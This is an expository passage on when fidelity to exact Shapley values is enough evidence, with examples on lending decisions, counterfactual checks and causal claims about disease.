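Approximation fidelity is enough when someone has already decided to use Shapley values with a particular value function and wants to compute them faster. They might be choosing between KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, deciding how many evaluations to run, or checking that a trained explainer can replace a slow calculation. A high Spearman correlation with the exact values is direct evidence of this fidelity if what matters is the order of the features.

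A lender that uses Shapley values to select the main reasons for a rejection is a borderline case. Fidelity to the exact values ensures that the lender applies its own rule correctly, and precision at $k$ is a better check of this than a correlation over all features. The lender still has to justify the value function, especially if some features are proxies for others. If two of the reasons come from collinear features, it should also check whether retraining the model would swap them.

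The direct way to check advice to a rejected applicant about what to change is to make that change to the input and run the model again, which takes one evaluation per change. The same method can check whether a model responds to a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Attributions can suggest which features to test first, but even exact Shapley values cannot replace the test.

Conclusions about the world, such as which measurements drive a disease, need still more evidence. Researchers would have to show that the ranking holds when the model is retrained and, separately, that the associations are causal. If the explanation is meant to help people make better decisions, the relevant evidence is a trial that compares their decisions with and without it.
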